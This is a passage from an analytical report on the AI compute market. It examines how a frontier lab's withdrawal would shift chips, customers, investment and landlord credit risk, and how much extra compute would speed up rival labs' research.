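In a typical run, each group of chips processes its own share of the training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their results, update the model and begin the next step. Nobody can start the next step until the slowest group has finished. If all the chips receive equal shares,

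time per step = time the slowest chip needs + time spent exchanging results that the chips cannot overlap with their calculations.

Mixing chip generations lengthens the first part. Suppose a GB200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100 in the same time, and a single run uses all of Colossus 1, with every chip given an equal share of the work. The 20,000 GB200s would finish early and wait for the other chips, so the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s, although its chips could do the work of 250,000.

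That is a loss of 12%, and engineers could recover some of it by giving the faster chips larger shares. Tom's Hardware, following the Mirae analysts, links the mixture of chips to reports that xAI got only 11% of its hardware's possible performance, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. That shortfall is too large for the simple arithmetic to explain. Different generations also need different software settings, which makes a mixed cluster harder to run, but most of the shortfall must have had other causes. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* notes that a lack of demand for Grok may have been one of them. A new user could avoid the problem by running a large job on the 150,000 H100s alone.

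Slow connections lengthen the second part. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and the site's aging network made this harder. Distance adds little delay to a single message, since light crosses 10 miles of optical fiber in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But the delays add up when chips exchange many small messages in each step, and the volume of data can be an even bigger obstacle.

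Suppose a model with a trillion weights is trained at two sites that each hold a full copy. After every step, each site has to send the other about a trillion numbers, which at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries a trillion bits per second would need 16 seconds, which could easily be longer than the calculation itself. The lab can install more fiber, compress the numbers or combine results less often, but all three take engineering work, and the last two may make training less effective.

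Using different kinds of chips, or chips in different places, causes fewer problems for inference. A lab runs many copies of the finished model, each on a small group of chips, and the copies answer different customers. If one group is slow, only its own customers wait. The lab can put one copy on H100s and another on GB200s, and a copy in Memphis doesn't need to exchange results with a copy in Oregon.

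| Work | Which chips must wait for each other | Problem with mixed generations | Problem with slow links between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large training run | All the chips in the run, at every step | Faster chips stand idle unless they get larger shares | Serious if the run spans several sites |
| Many small experiments | Only the chips in the same experiment | Small if each experiment uses one type of chip | Small if each experiment stays at one site |
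| Inference | Only the chips that hold the same copy of the model | Small if each copy uses one type of chip | Small |

Anthropic said that the chips in Colossus 1 would directly improve capacity for its subscribers, which suggests they would be used for inference. Such a cluster can still help research. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, so each customer it serves from Colossus 1 can free a better-connected chip elsewhere for training. Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of inference, because the model has to make many attempts at each task. A rival that took over a cluster poorly suited to training might therefore have more chips for the work leading up to its next flagship run, even if it could not use the cluster for the run itself.

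### Moving to a different type of chip

None of the three transfers required a lab to change its type of chip. Anthropic was already running Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips when it rented Colossus 1, so it could use software it had already tested. If Anthropic itself left, it would free up many Trainium chips and TPUs, which fewer labs know how to use.

A lab that has trained only on Nvidia GPUs would first have to adapt its code to run on TPUs or Trainium. Programs for Nvidia GPUs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which doesn't run on those chips. Much of the code that describes a model is easier to move, because general tools such as PyTorch and JAX can translate it for different hardware. But the heaviest calculations usually depend on kernels, short programs that engineers tune to the memory and circuits of one chip. The lab would have to replace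 or rewrite these, and a poor kernel can waste much of the new hardware's performance.

The lab also has to divide the model differently. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers spread them over many and try to keep the chips that exchange the most data close together. In Nvidia's newer racks, each of the 72 GPUs can exchange data quickly with any other. A TPU has fast connections to its neighbors in a grid, and data for more distant chips must pass through the ones between. A layout that works well on one system can therefore leave chips on the other idle while they wait for data.

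The lab then has to test the new chips. Different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, and the translation software can contain bugs that don't cause a crash. Over a long training run, small errors can build up until the model stops improving or comes out worse than it should. The lab would normally train smaller models on both types of chip and compare the results before risking months of work on the new one. It also has to adapt the systems that feed in data, save progress and keep training going when a chip fails.

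The companies in these deals have not reported how long this takes. A team that has never used the chips would probably need months before it trusted them with a frontier training run. Inference should take less time, because the lab only has to run a finished model and can check its answers against those from the old hardware. Both estimates are guesses, and the time would also depend on help from Google's or Amazon's engineers, which the companies would have strong reason to offer if the chips were idle.

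Rivals could use a departing lab's chips sooner if they had advance notice, because they could prepare their software before the chips arrived. Anthropic linked its recent revenue growth to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Rivals would not have that lead time if a lab withdrew suddenly.

Anthropic would be unusually well placed to absorb another lab's hardware. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company has built its own software layer to distribute work across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. If Anthropic were the lab that left, the market would lose its most flexible user, and rivals would take over Anthropic's chips without the software that made them interchangeable.

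### Unwilling tenants and a glut

Everyone involved in the three transfers wanted them to happen. SpaceX had spare chips and was about to sell shares. Renting out the chips gave it revenue to show investors and spared it a possible multibillion-dollar write-down, according to Axios. OpenAI gave up two projects it had never been bound to. A lab that wanted to keep its chips from rivals would not cooperate like this.

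Anthropic could in principle keep paying Amazon for idle chips until 2036, but it could not keep SpaceX's chips past the middle of 2027 unless SpaceX agreed, because SpaceX can end the agreements. From December 2026, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as its total bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. SpaceX, which runs a competing lab, can therefore take back a sizable part of Anthropic's 2027 compute on 90 days' notice. Musk has also claimed a right to reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", though it is unclear whether the contracts contain such a clause.

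A refusal would be less effective for capacity that hasn't been built. Once OpenAI and Oracle dropped the Abilene expansion, they had no say in who leased the site next, and both companies that showed interest compete with OpenAI. To keep such a site from its rivals, a lab would have to sign the lease before they did and pay for a building it didn't want.

How quickly capacity can pass to another company also depends on demand. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that, if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the compute shortage. SpaceX was defending its decision not to file the contracts, so it had a reason to sound confident. But Google did sign up within weeks of the Anthropic deal, and so did Reflection AI, a startup that was still training its first openly available models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute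 from SpaceX* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer said in October that new chips were paying for themselves in less than a year.

Renting out compute became so profitable that it began to compete with SpaceX's own research. The company's AI division brought in about $7.56 billion in the third quarter, just over half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. By late November, Musk had pushed aside some internal projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine, and told engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). At these prices, an owner has a strong incentive to rent a departing lab's chips to the next customer.

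The high rents of 2026 may not last. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he expected too much computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and that he looked forward to renting cheaply then. Microsoft's decision to lease 700 megawatts in Abilene at about the same time is in some tension with his forecast, but a company can expect a glut in two years and still need chips now. The high rents are also consistent with his forecast, because when new chips pay for themselves within a year, investors have a strong reason to build more, which is how an oversupply usually begins.

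A large withdrawal would make a glut of chips more likely. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had nearly five times as much compute as Colossus 1, and it would stop using all of it at about the same time. If the market were already weak, the chips might sit idle for a year or more.

Rivals would lose very little while those chips sat idle, because in a glut they could rent similar ones cheaply elsewhere. Unfinished projects would suffer the lasting damage, because a developer in Crusoe's position might not find a company like Microsoft to take the lease.

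## Would the money go to rivals or leave the industry?

If a leading lab left the industry, most of its customers would probably start paying another lab for similar models. Investors and lenders could back a different lab, or decide that AI data centers had become too risky and put their money elsewhere. Much would depend on whether the lab had left by choice or because it could no longer pay its bills.

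### What customers would do

Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic disclosed its $17 billion in an amended prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. OpenAI's $10 billion is less certain because it comes from an unnamed source in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

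OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). An earlier figure was about $70 billion. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that different accounting explains part of the gap.

Much of this revenue could move quickly, because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Some wouldn't have to change suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude and also compete with it. Switching still takes some work, because a company that has built Claude into its software has to adjust its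 instructions to the new model and test the results.

Customers' preferences have shifted quickly before. OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). In 2026, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, while OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% after it released new models and cut prices. thezvi attributed the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with rivals' models, although others blamed a seasonal dip.

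Neither episode proves that existing customers left. The market was growing so fast that OpenAI could have lost half its share without losing a single customer, and in the third quarter of 2026 both companies grew. There is better evidence that new spending goes to whichever lab has the most attractive models at the time. If a lab closed, its existing customers would have to choose again too.

Rivals would need chips to serve the departing lab's customers, but fewer than the size of the revenue suggests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. After partner fees and marketing, 66 cents of each dollar remained. At the same serving cost per dollar, $17 billion of quarterly revenue would cost about $2.5 billion to serve, one-fourth of Anthropic's third-quarter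 compute spending.

If OpenAI won half of Anthropic's revenue on the same terms, it would have about $5.6 billion more each quarter to spend on research. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI, so the extra money would be equal to around half of that loss. OpenAI might earn less per dollar of revenue than Anthropic did, especially if it kept cutting prices, but it would be under less pressure to cut them with one competitor gone. Some spending would also disappear, because customers who valued Claude for tasks that other models did less well would probably buy less.

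American labs would be better placed than Chinese ones to win the departing lab's customers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued in December 2026 that if the US slowed AI development, American labs would lose revenue but the money "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs". It was discussing limits on all the leading American labs, or delays to their releases. The argument would be stronger if only one lab withdrew, because its customers could still choose other American models.

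Chinese companies also have little spare capacity. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If that ratio held in the third quarter, they earned roughly $2.7 billion. Winning a third of Anthropic's revenue would have tripled their sales, and they would have needed the chips to serve the new customers. They could still gain customers who care mainly about price.

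### Where investors might turn

Investors have funded several labs at once. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Techzine. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic broke that record with its $81.3 billion offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. These deals total more than $300 billion in a year, though part of SpaceX's money is for rockets and satellites.

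The private buyers of Anthropic's shares all supply chips, memory or computing capacity to the AI industry. If Anthropic stopped, they would have a strong business reason to finance another lab that would use their products. Ordinary shareholders would have no such reason, since they could sell their Anthropic shares and invest in an oil company as easily as in SpaceX.

OpenAI would be the most obvious alternative for investors who wanted to stay with a frontier lab, but it has had some difficulty raising money itself. It postponed its stock market listing to 2027. In November it was still completing a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and had closed an initial $11 billion. SoftBank, one of its largest backers, reportedly had to cut a loan secured on OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders had trouble valuing an unlisted company, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global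 sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

Money that investors have already given a lab would stay with it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its listing, because its co-founders sold the rest of the shares. With the private sale and the $131.7 billion it held in June, Anthropic would have about $237 billion, before counting what it has earned and spent since. If Anthropic withdrew, this money wouldn't reach other labs unless Anthropic returned it to shareholders who then invested in them. Much of it would probably go to the owners of the chips Anthropic uses, whom it would have to keep paying.

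### When a large tenant stops paying

The companies that rent chips to labs also borrow money, and their lenders count on the rent for repayment. If a large customer stopped paying, it could also harm plans for new data centers.

Suppose a landlord borrows $10 billion at 5% interest to fill a building with chips. In the first year it pays $0.5 billion in interest, $2 billion toward repaying the loan, and $1 billion for the building and electricity. A lab rents everything for $4 billion a year, which leaves the landlord $0.5 billion.

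Then the lab stops paying. The landlord finds a new tenant, who offers only $3 billion. The landlord accepts, although it loses $0.5 billion a year, because it would still owe almost all of its costs if the chips stood idle. The chips keep running, and a rival may well be using them.

But the landlord had planned a second, identical building. Its lenders have just seen a large tenant default, and they now want 7.5% interest, which raises the first-year cost from $3.5 billion to $3.75 billion. They also expect rent of only $3 billion, so the landlord cancels the building. In a year or two, rivals will have fewer new chips to rent than they otherwise would have. Lenders may then treat other landlords the same way, including some that never rented to the lab.

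Oracle's finances in 2026 resembled the early part of this example, although its tenant, OpenAI, had not stopped paying. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. According to Cyprus Mail (2025), the rating agency Moody's was already warning about "counterparty risk", the danger that a customer fails to meet its commitments.

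Oracle signed about $260 billion of data center leases and borrowed heavily to supply its AI customers. Its debt was about 4.3 times its annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, according to a Reuters analysis published by Euronext. The ratio was below 1 at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

On July 9, 2026, S&P Global Ratings lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above "junk" (debt with a high risk of default). According to PPC Land's account of S&P's reasons, OpenAI made up about half of the $638 billion that customers had contracted to pay Oracle in future. S&P warned that if OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might be unable to get out of its data center commitments, or might have to re-lease the data centers on worse terms. S&P also thought Oracle would suffer more in a downturn than other hyperscalers, because it depends more on outside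 customers and has less financial flexibility.

Lenders did demand more from Oracle. In February, it sold bonds due in 2029 that paid investors 4.6% a year. In November, it had to offer 7% on bonds due the same year, according to Protos' *Nvidia’s bad news is even worse for Oracle*. On $10 billion of debt, the difference is $240 million a year. About $95 million of that comes from a rise in US government bond rates, and the other $145 million from the larger premium that investors wanted for lending to Oracle.

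The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose even more sharply over a year, from 0.58% to about 3.05% of the insured amount annually. If we assume, as this market commonly does, that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, 3.05% implies a default risk of about 5% a year. The true expected risk is probably lower, because sellers also want a profit.

OpenAI was only part of the reason. Investors were also reacting to Oracle's own spending, and regulators had delayed a permit for the data center it was developing for OpenAI in New Mexico. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) reports that an $18 billion loan for that project was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar. Dubitsky had been predicting trouble for Oracle since 2025, and he expects its rating to fall much further.

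Higher interest didn't stop Oracle from borrowing. Investors wanted to buy $38 billion of its bonds in November, when it was selling only $10 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. Oracle also sold $10 billion of new shares and announced that it now had all the money it needed for its contract with OpenAI. But its shares soon fell almost 13% below the price the new investors had paid, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026). Oracle can pay to build the data centers, but it still needs OpenAI to pay for using them.

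### How much landlords depend on one lab

Other companies that rent out computing capacity also have large exposures, but most could absorb a loss more easily than Oracle. Microsoft's figures come from its October 28 filing, as reported in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

| Landlord | Dependence on one customer | Period | What would soften the loss |
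|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI accounted for about half of $638 billion in contracted future revenue. | Mid-2026 | Other labs might rent the chips, but Oracle has few uses of its own for them. |
| Microsoft | OpenAI provided $10 billion, or 11%, of revenue and owed Microsoft $7.2 billion. | Quarter to September 2026 | Microsoft could use the chips for its own products or rent them to its many other cloud customers. |
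| CoreWeave | One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of revenue. CoreWeave also had $22 billion of contracts with OpenAI. | 2025 | Microsoft would still owe rent if a lab that used the chips through it stopped. |
| SpaceX | One customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided $5.03 billion, about a third of revenue. | Third quarter of 2026 | SpaceX could use the chips for its own lab or offer them to customers such as Google. |

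If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose more than cloud revenue. It owned 24% of OpenAI in September, and it also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, under an agreement that runs to 2030. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) puts Microsoft's contracted future business revenue at $677 billion. OpenAI's $250 billion cloud contract equals more than a third of that total, although Microsoft must already have delivered some of what OpenAI ordered.

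Amazon and Google have a similar double interest in Anthropic. They owned a combined 28.4% of the company after its listing, a stake worth about $412 billion on the first day of trading. They could lose most of that value if Anthropic closed.

Even the financially strongest data center owners rely increasingly on outside money. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects all six hyperscalers it follows to spend more cash than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. More expensive credit would therefore affect nearly everyone who builds data centers for AI. Alphabet or Microsoft could keep building for longer than Oracle because they have less debt and large profits from other businesses.

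### Leaving by choice and running out of money

Anthropic shows what a voluntary departure might look like. It had its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. When it listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business pressure.

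If Anthropic stopped for that reason, its customers would still want AI models and would take their spending to other labs. Those labs would have more income to rent the chips. Anthropic would keep paying its landlords rent until they agreed on new tenants, and lenders would have little reason to doubt that data centers paid for themselves. But they might worry that other labs or governments would reach the same conclusion about safety, and ask new tenants to pay more in advance. Oracle had begun to require advance payments in some contracts by the summer of 2026, even while demand was strong.

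Anthropic could not keep paying forever without customers. Its five compute deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the providers had delivered everything, according to Tom's Hardware. That is one and a half times its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. If it spent its roughly $237 billion on the $70.7 billion due in the first year and $103 billion a year after that, the money would last about two and a half years, ignoring salaries and any remaining income. It could last longer if construction ran late or Anthropic ended its agreements with SpaceX. A lab that left with plenty of money could still default later, but its providers would have had time to prepare.

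OpenAI would be in a weaker position if investors stopped supporting it. Its third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue. Microsoft alone recorded about as much revenue from OpenAI in that quarter as OpenAI reportedly earned from all its customers, and OpenAI also has to pay other compute providers. In February 2026 it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. It can spend that much only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep providing money.

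If OpenAI defaulted, the consequences for lenders would depend on the cause. It might have lost its customers to Anthropic and Google, which would then need more chips and could take over many of its data centers. But if customers were unwilling to pay enough to cover any frontier lab's spending, the other labs would soon be in trouble too. S&P has warned that demand for compute could reverse if the leading labs cannot raise outside money or stop subsidizing their customers.

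Anthropic's results partly support the more hopeful explanation. Its revenue is several times the cost of serving customers, and came close to covering its research too. This suggests that a failure at OpenAI alone would not prove that AI chips cannot earn back their cost. But lenders might react before they knew whether the chips could, and would probably charge every landlord more for some months.

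If OpenAI failed, even a modest cut in construction could leave its rivals with less compute than if it had survived. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which OpenAI uses 12, and expects to triple the total in a year, as it did in 2025. Of the 200 new units, 24 are meant for OpenAI and 176 for everyone else. If OpenAI fails and the others take over its 12 units, they still end up with less compute if lenders' caution reduces their 176 new units by more than 7%. If someone also finishes the 24 units meant for OpenAI and rents them to the others, that threshold rises to about 20%.

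The shortfall would develop slowly, because landlords have already paid for many of the chips and buildings due within the next year. Rivals could therefore have more compute in the first months after a bankruptcy and less a year or two later. DeepMind would probably be affected least, since Alphabet can pay for much of its construction with income from its other businesses. Labs that rent from heavily indebted landlords would run short first.

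## How much faster would rivals progress with the extra chips?

A rival that took over some of a departing lab's chips could train a larger model, run more experiments, or both. Rough calculations suggest that a third more compute would put it one to three months ahead of its earlier schedule. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from years when people still did nearly all the research.

### How chips and researchers combine

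Economists use a production function to describe how inputs turn into output. In AI research, the output is better methods. The main inputs are research compute and research labor, which means the work of devising experiments and making sense of the results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect them with two formulas. The first gives the pace of progress:

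improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The second gives the research effort F that goes into it:

F = [γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The quality of a lab's methods. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. |
| θ | A constant that sets the overall pace. |
| φ | The effect of past progress on new progress. At 1, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. Below 1, ideas get harder to find. |
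| λ | An allowance for duplicated work, never above 1. At 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to double its pace. |
| K | Research compute. |
| L | Research labor. |
| γ | The weight of compute relative to labor, between 0 and 1. |
| σ | The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily chips can stand in for researchers or researchers for chips. |

When σ is exactly 1, the second formula no longer works, and F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ) takes its place.

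The bakery in the first section had an elasticity of 0, because another oven was useless without more bakers. AI research is probably more flexible. Suppose a lab starts with one unit of compute and one of labor, gives them equal weight (γ = 0.5), and then gets more chips but no more researchers. Its research effort, which was 1, changes as follows:

| Elasticity σ | A third more chips | 4 times the chips | 16 times the chips | Unlimited chips |
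|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 4.00 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 6.79 | no limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, the scarcer input limits research. At 0.5, even unlimited chips only double research effort, because the lab runs short of people who can decide how to use them. Above 1, chips can replace people. The lab can try thousands of variants of an idea and needs less insight into which will work.

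With a third more chips, though, elasticities of 0.5 and 2.58 give nearly the same increase in effort, 14% and 16%. Only an elasticity close to 0 would make a big difference. Which input the lab was short of beforehand often matters more. With an elasticity of 0.5, a third more chips increases effort by 25% at a lab that starts with four units of labor for each unit of compute, but by only 5% at a lab that starts with four units of compute for each unit of labor.

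### Estimating the elasticity from what labs bought

Nobody can observe the elasticity σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from how labs responded to prices. Suppose compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more compute per employee, while a lab that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same ratio. If labs minimize costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by σ percent.

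They collected 27 yearly observations from four labs: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023. They measured labor by each lab's total headcount, which includes sales and office staff. For wages, they used DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price per calculation of the chips each lab was probably using.

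Whitfill and Wu's weakest figure is their estimate of research compute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They therefore took public estimates of the compute used to train each lab's released models and assumed that research compute was a third of that, for every lab in every year.

They then estimated the elasticity in two ways. One simply counts research compute and gives 2.58, which means that a lab would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data, so the estimate is clearly above 1.

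The other version counts experiments close to the size of the lab's best models. Suppose a lab's research compute grows over a few years from 100 units to 1,000, while the compute used to train its best model grows from 300 to 3,000. The lab can't run any more experiments of frontier size than before, because each one takes ten times as much compute. This version estimates the elasticity at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 with the same allowance). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in combination.

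The two estimates conflict because one is based on the price of a single calculation and the other on the price of a frontier-size experiment. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of them per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But frontier models grew so fast that experiments at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Labs did not respond by replacing experiments with people, which suggests that they couldn't.

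Whitfill and Wu do not say that either version is right. They note that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left its estimate unchanged, but the estimate changed a great deal. That counts in favor of the second version, but their assumption about research compute weakens that version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect Whitfill and Wu want to measure. The second version also fits the data suspiciously well, explaining 98% of the variation, probably because the same compute series appears on both sides of the equation.

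Their checks also weaken the first result more than they acknowledge. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Using only data from 2020 onward, they got 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would mean that chips and people are mild complements rather than strong substitutes.

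Another objection is that the model treats all researchers as alike. A lab might be able to replace chips with better or faster researchers, even if it couldn't do so with more of the same kind. Labs could not easily hire such people at any price, so past spending provides little evidence of their effect.

Under the second version, if a rival that inherits chips increases both the size of its next flagship model and its research compute by a third, it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Its next model will be better because it is larger, but the rival won't find new methods any faster. To find them faster, it would have to limit the flagship's size and use the new chips for experiments.

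Some forecasters assume that compute is the binding constraint. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does so because the assumption is plausible and simplifies the model, and warns that its forecasts hold only as long as the assumption does. Labs that are very short of chips provide some evidence for it. The Chinese developer Zhipu postponed releases in 2026 after losing access to some advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But American labs were making their models harder to copy at about the same time, which could also slow Chinese developers. And Zhipu's difficulties are weak evidence of how much a lab with a million H100 equivalents would gain from a third more.

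### Methods that only pay off at large scale

Some ideas are valuable only to a lab with a lot of chips, so compute and ideas are not as separate as this report has treated them so far. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, examined where past improvements came from. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT researchers tested important innovations from that period on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the measured improvement came from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute. The largest part came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

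A made-up example shows why this makes it hard to divide the credit. Suppose a new method is as good as doubling the compute in a small training run, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A lab adopts the method and also increases its compute 1,000-fold. The method's advantage grows from 2 to 16, so the lab would need 16,000 times its original compute to match the result with the old method. The extra chips alone would have given a 1,000-fold improvement, and the new method alone a twofold one. Multiplying these gives only 2,000, and the remaining factor of eight comes from having both.

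A lab with few chips may test a good method, see little benefit and drop it, so a leading lab knows some things because it could run large tests. If that lab withdrew and its rivals got its chips, they could repeat some of those tests. But they would still need to know which methods to test, and a third more compute would only modestly increase the scale of their tests. In the example, the method's advantage would grow by only 9%.

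The finding also casts doubt on the idea that chip shortages make labs more inventive. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover better methods faster than labs with more. Labs with more compute can run more experiments. China has produced important efficiency improvements, but in ChinaTalk's view American innovations far outnumber them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a lab without enough compute for large tests can still reconstruct methods that others have already shown to work. This approach depends on another lab testing the methods first.

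### Two ways to convert chips into time

A few researchers have directly estimated how much a compute advantage is worth. The two estimates below compare American and Chinese labs, so applying them to a group of American rivals is an extrapolation.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, started from the roughly 16-fold compute advantage of the top American labs. From the way capabilities had risen with compute in the past, it estimated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

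months gained = 3.25 × log₂(new compute ÷ old compute)

Because the gain is logarithmic, each further month takes more chips than the last. A lab that goes from 100,000 chips to 200,000 gains 3.25 months, and it needs another 200,000 to gain the next 3.25.

Chinese models trail by only about seven months, which is less than this conversion implies. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and thinks it recovers about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is the same conversion in reverse. But if distillation were useless, a seven-month gap would imply only 1.75 months per doubling. The gap alone therefore cannot confirm the conversion, and the true value could be lower than 3.25 months.

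The other conversion is about speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, suggests that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. This might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain is smaller than the compute advantage because research is hard to divide into parts that can run at the same time. If the relationship has the same form at other sizes, then

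research speed = (new compute ÷ old compute)^0.512

because 3.5^0.512 is about 1.9. Parrack presents the figure as a rough possibility and not as a measurement.

IFP's conversion gives a lab a head start of fixed length. Parrack's gives it a faster pace, so its lead grows with time.

### When four labs become three

Suppose four equal labs lead the field, one leaves, and the other three divide its chips equally. Each now has 1.33 times its previous compute. That is a one-time gain of about 1.3 months of progress under IFP's conversion. Parrack's conversion instead gives each lab a research speedup of about 16%, which adds up to about 1.9 months of progress over a year. The total gain from the speedup exceeds the one-time gain after eight or nine months. The two conversions probably count some of the same benefits, so adding their results would exaggerate the effect.

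The result also holds if the three labs take over the departed lab's customers. Serving those customers would use some of the new chips, but if all four labs had split their compute between customers and research in the same proportions, the three labs' research compute would still rise by a third.

The table repeats the calculation for the increases in compute estimated earlier for the real labs at the end of 2025.

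| What happens to the chips | Increase in each recipient's compute | One-time gain at 3.25 months per doubling | Increase in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal labs share a fourth lab's chips | 33% | 1.3 months | 16% |
| One of the three takes all of them | 100% | 3.3 months | 43% |
| Four frontier labs take over Anthropic's chips | 24% | 1.0 month | 12% |
| All users of AI compute share Anthropic's chips | 8–11% | 0.4–0.5 months | 4–5% |
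| Four frontier labs take over OpenAI's chips | 40% | 1.6 months | 19% |
| All users of AI compute share OpenAI's chips | 12–17% | 0.5–0.7 months | 6–8% |

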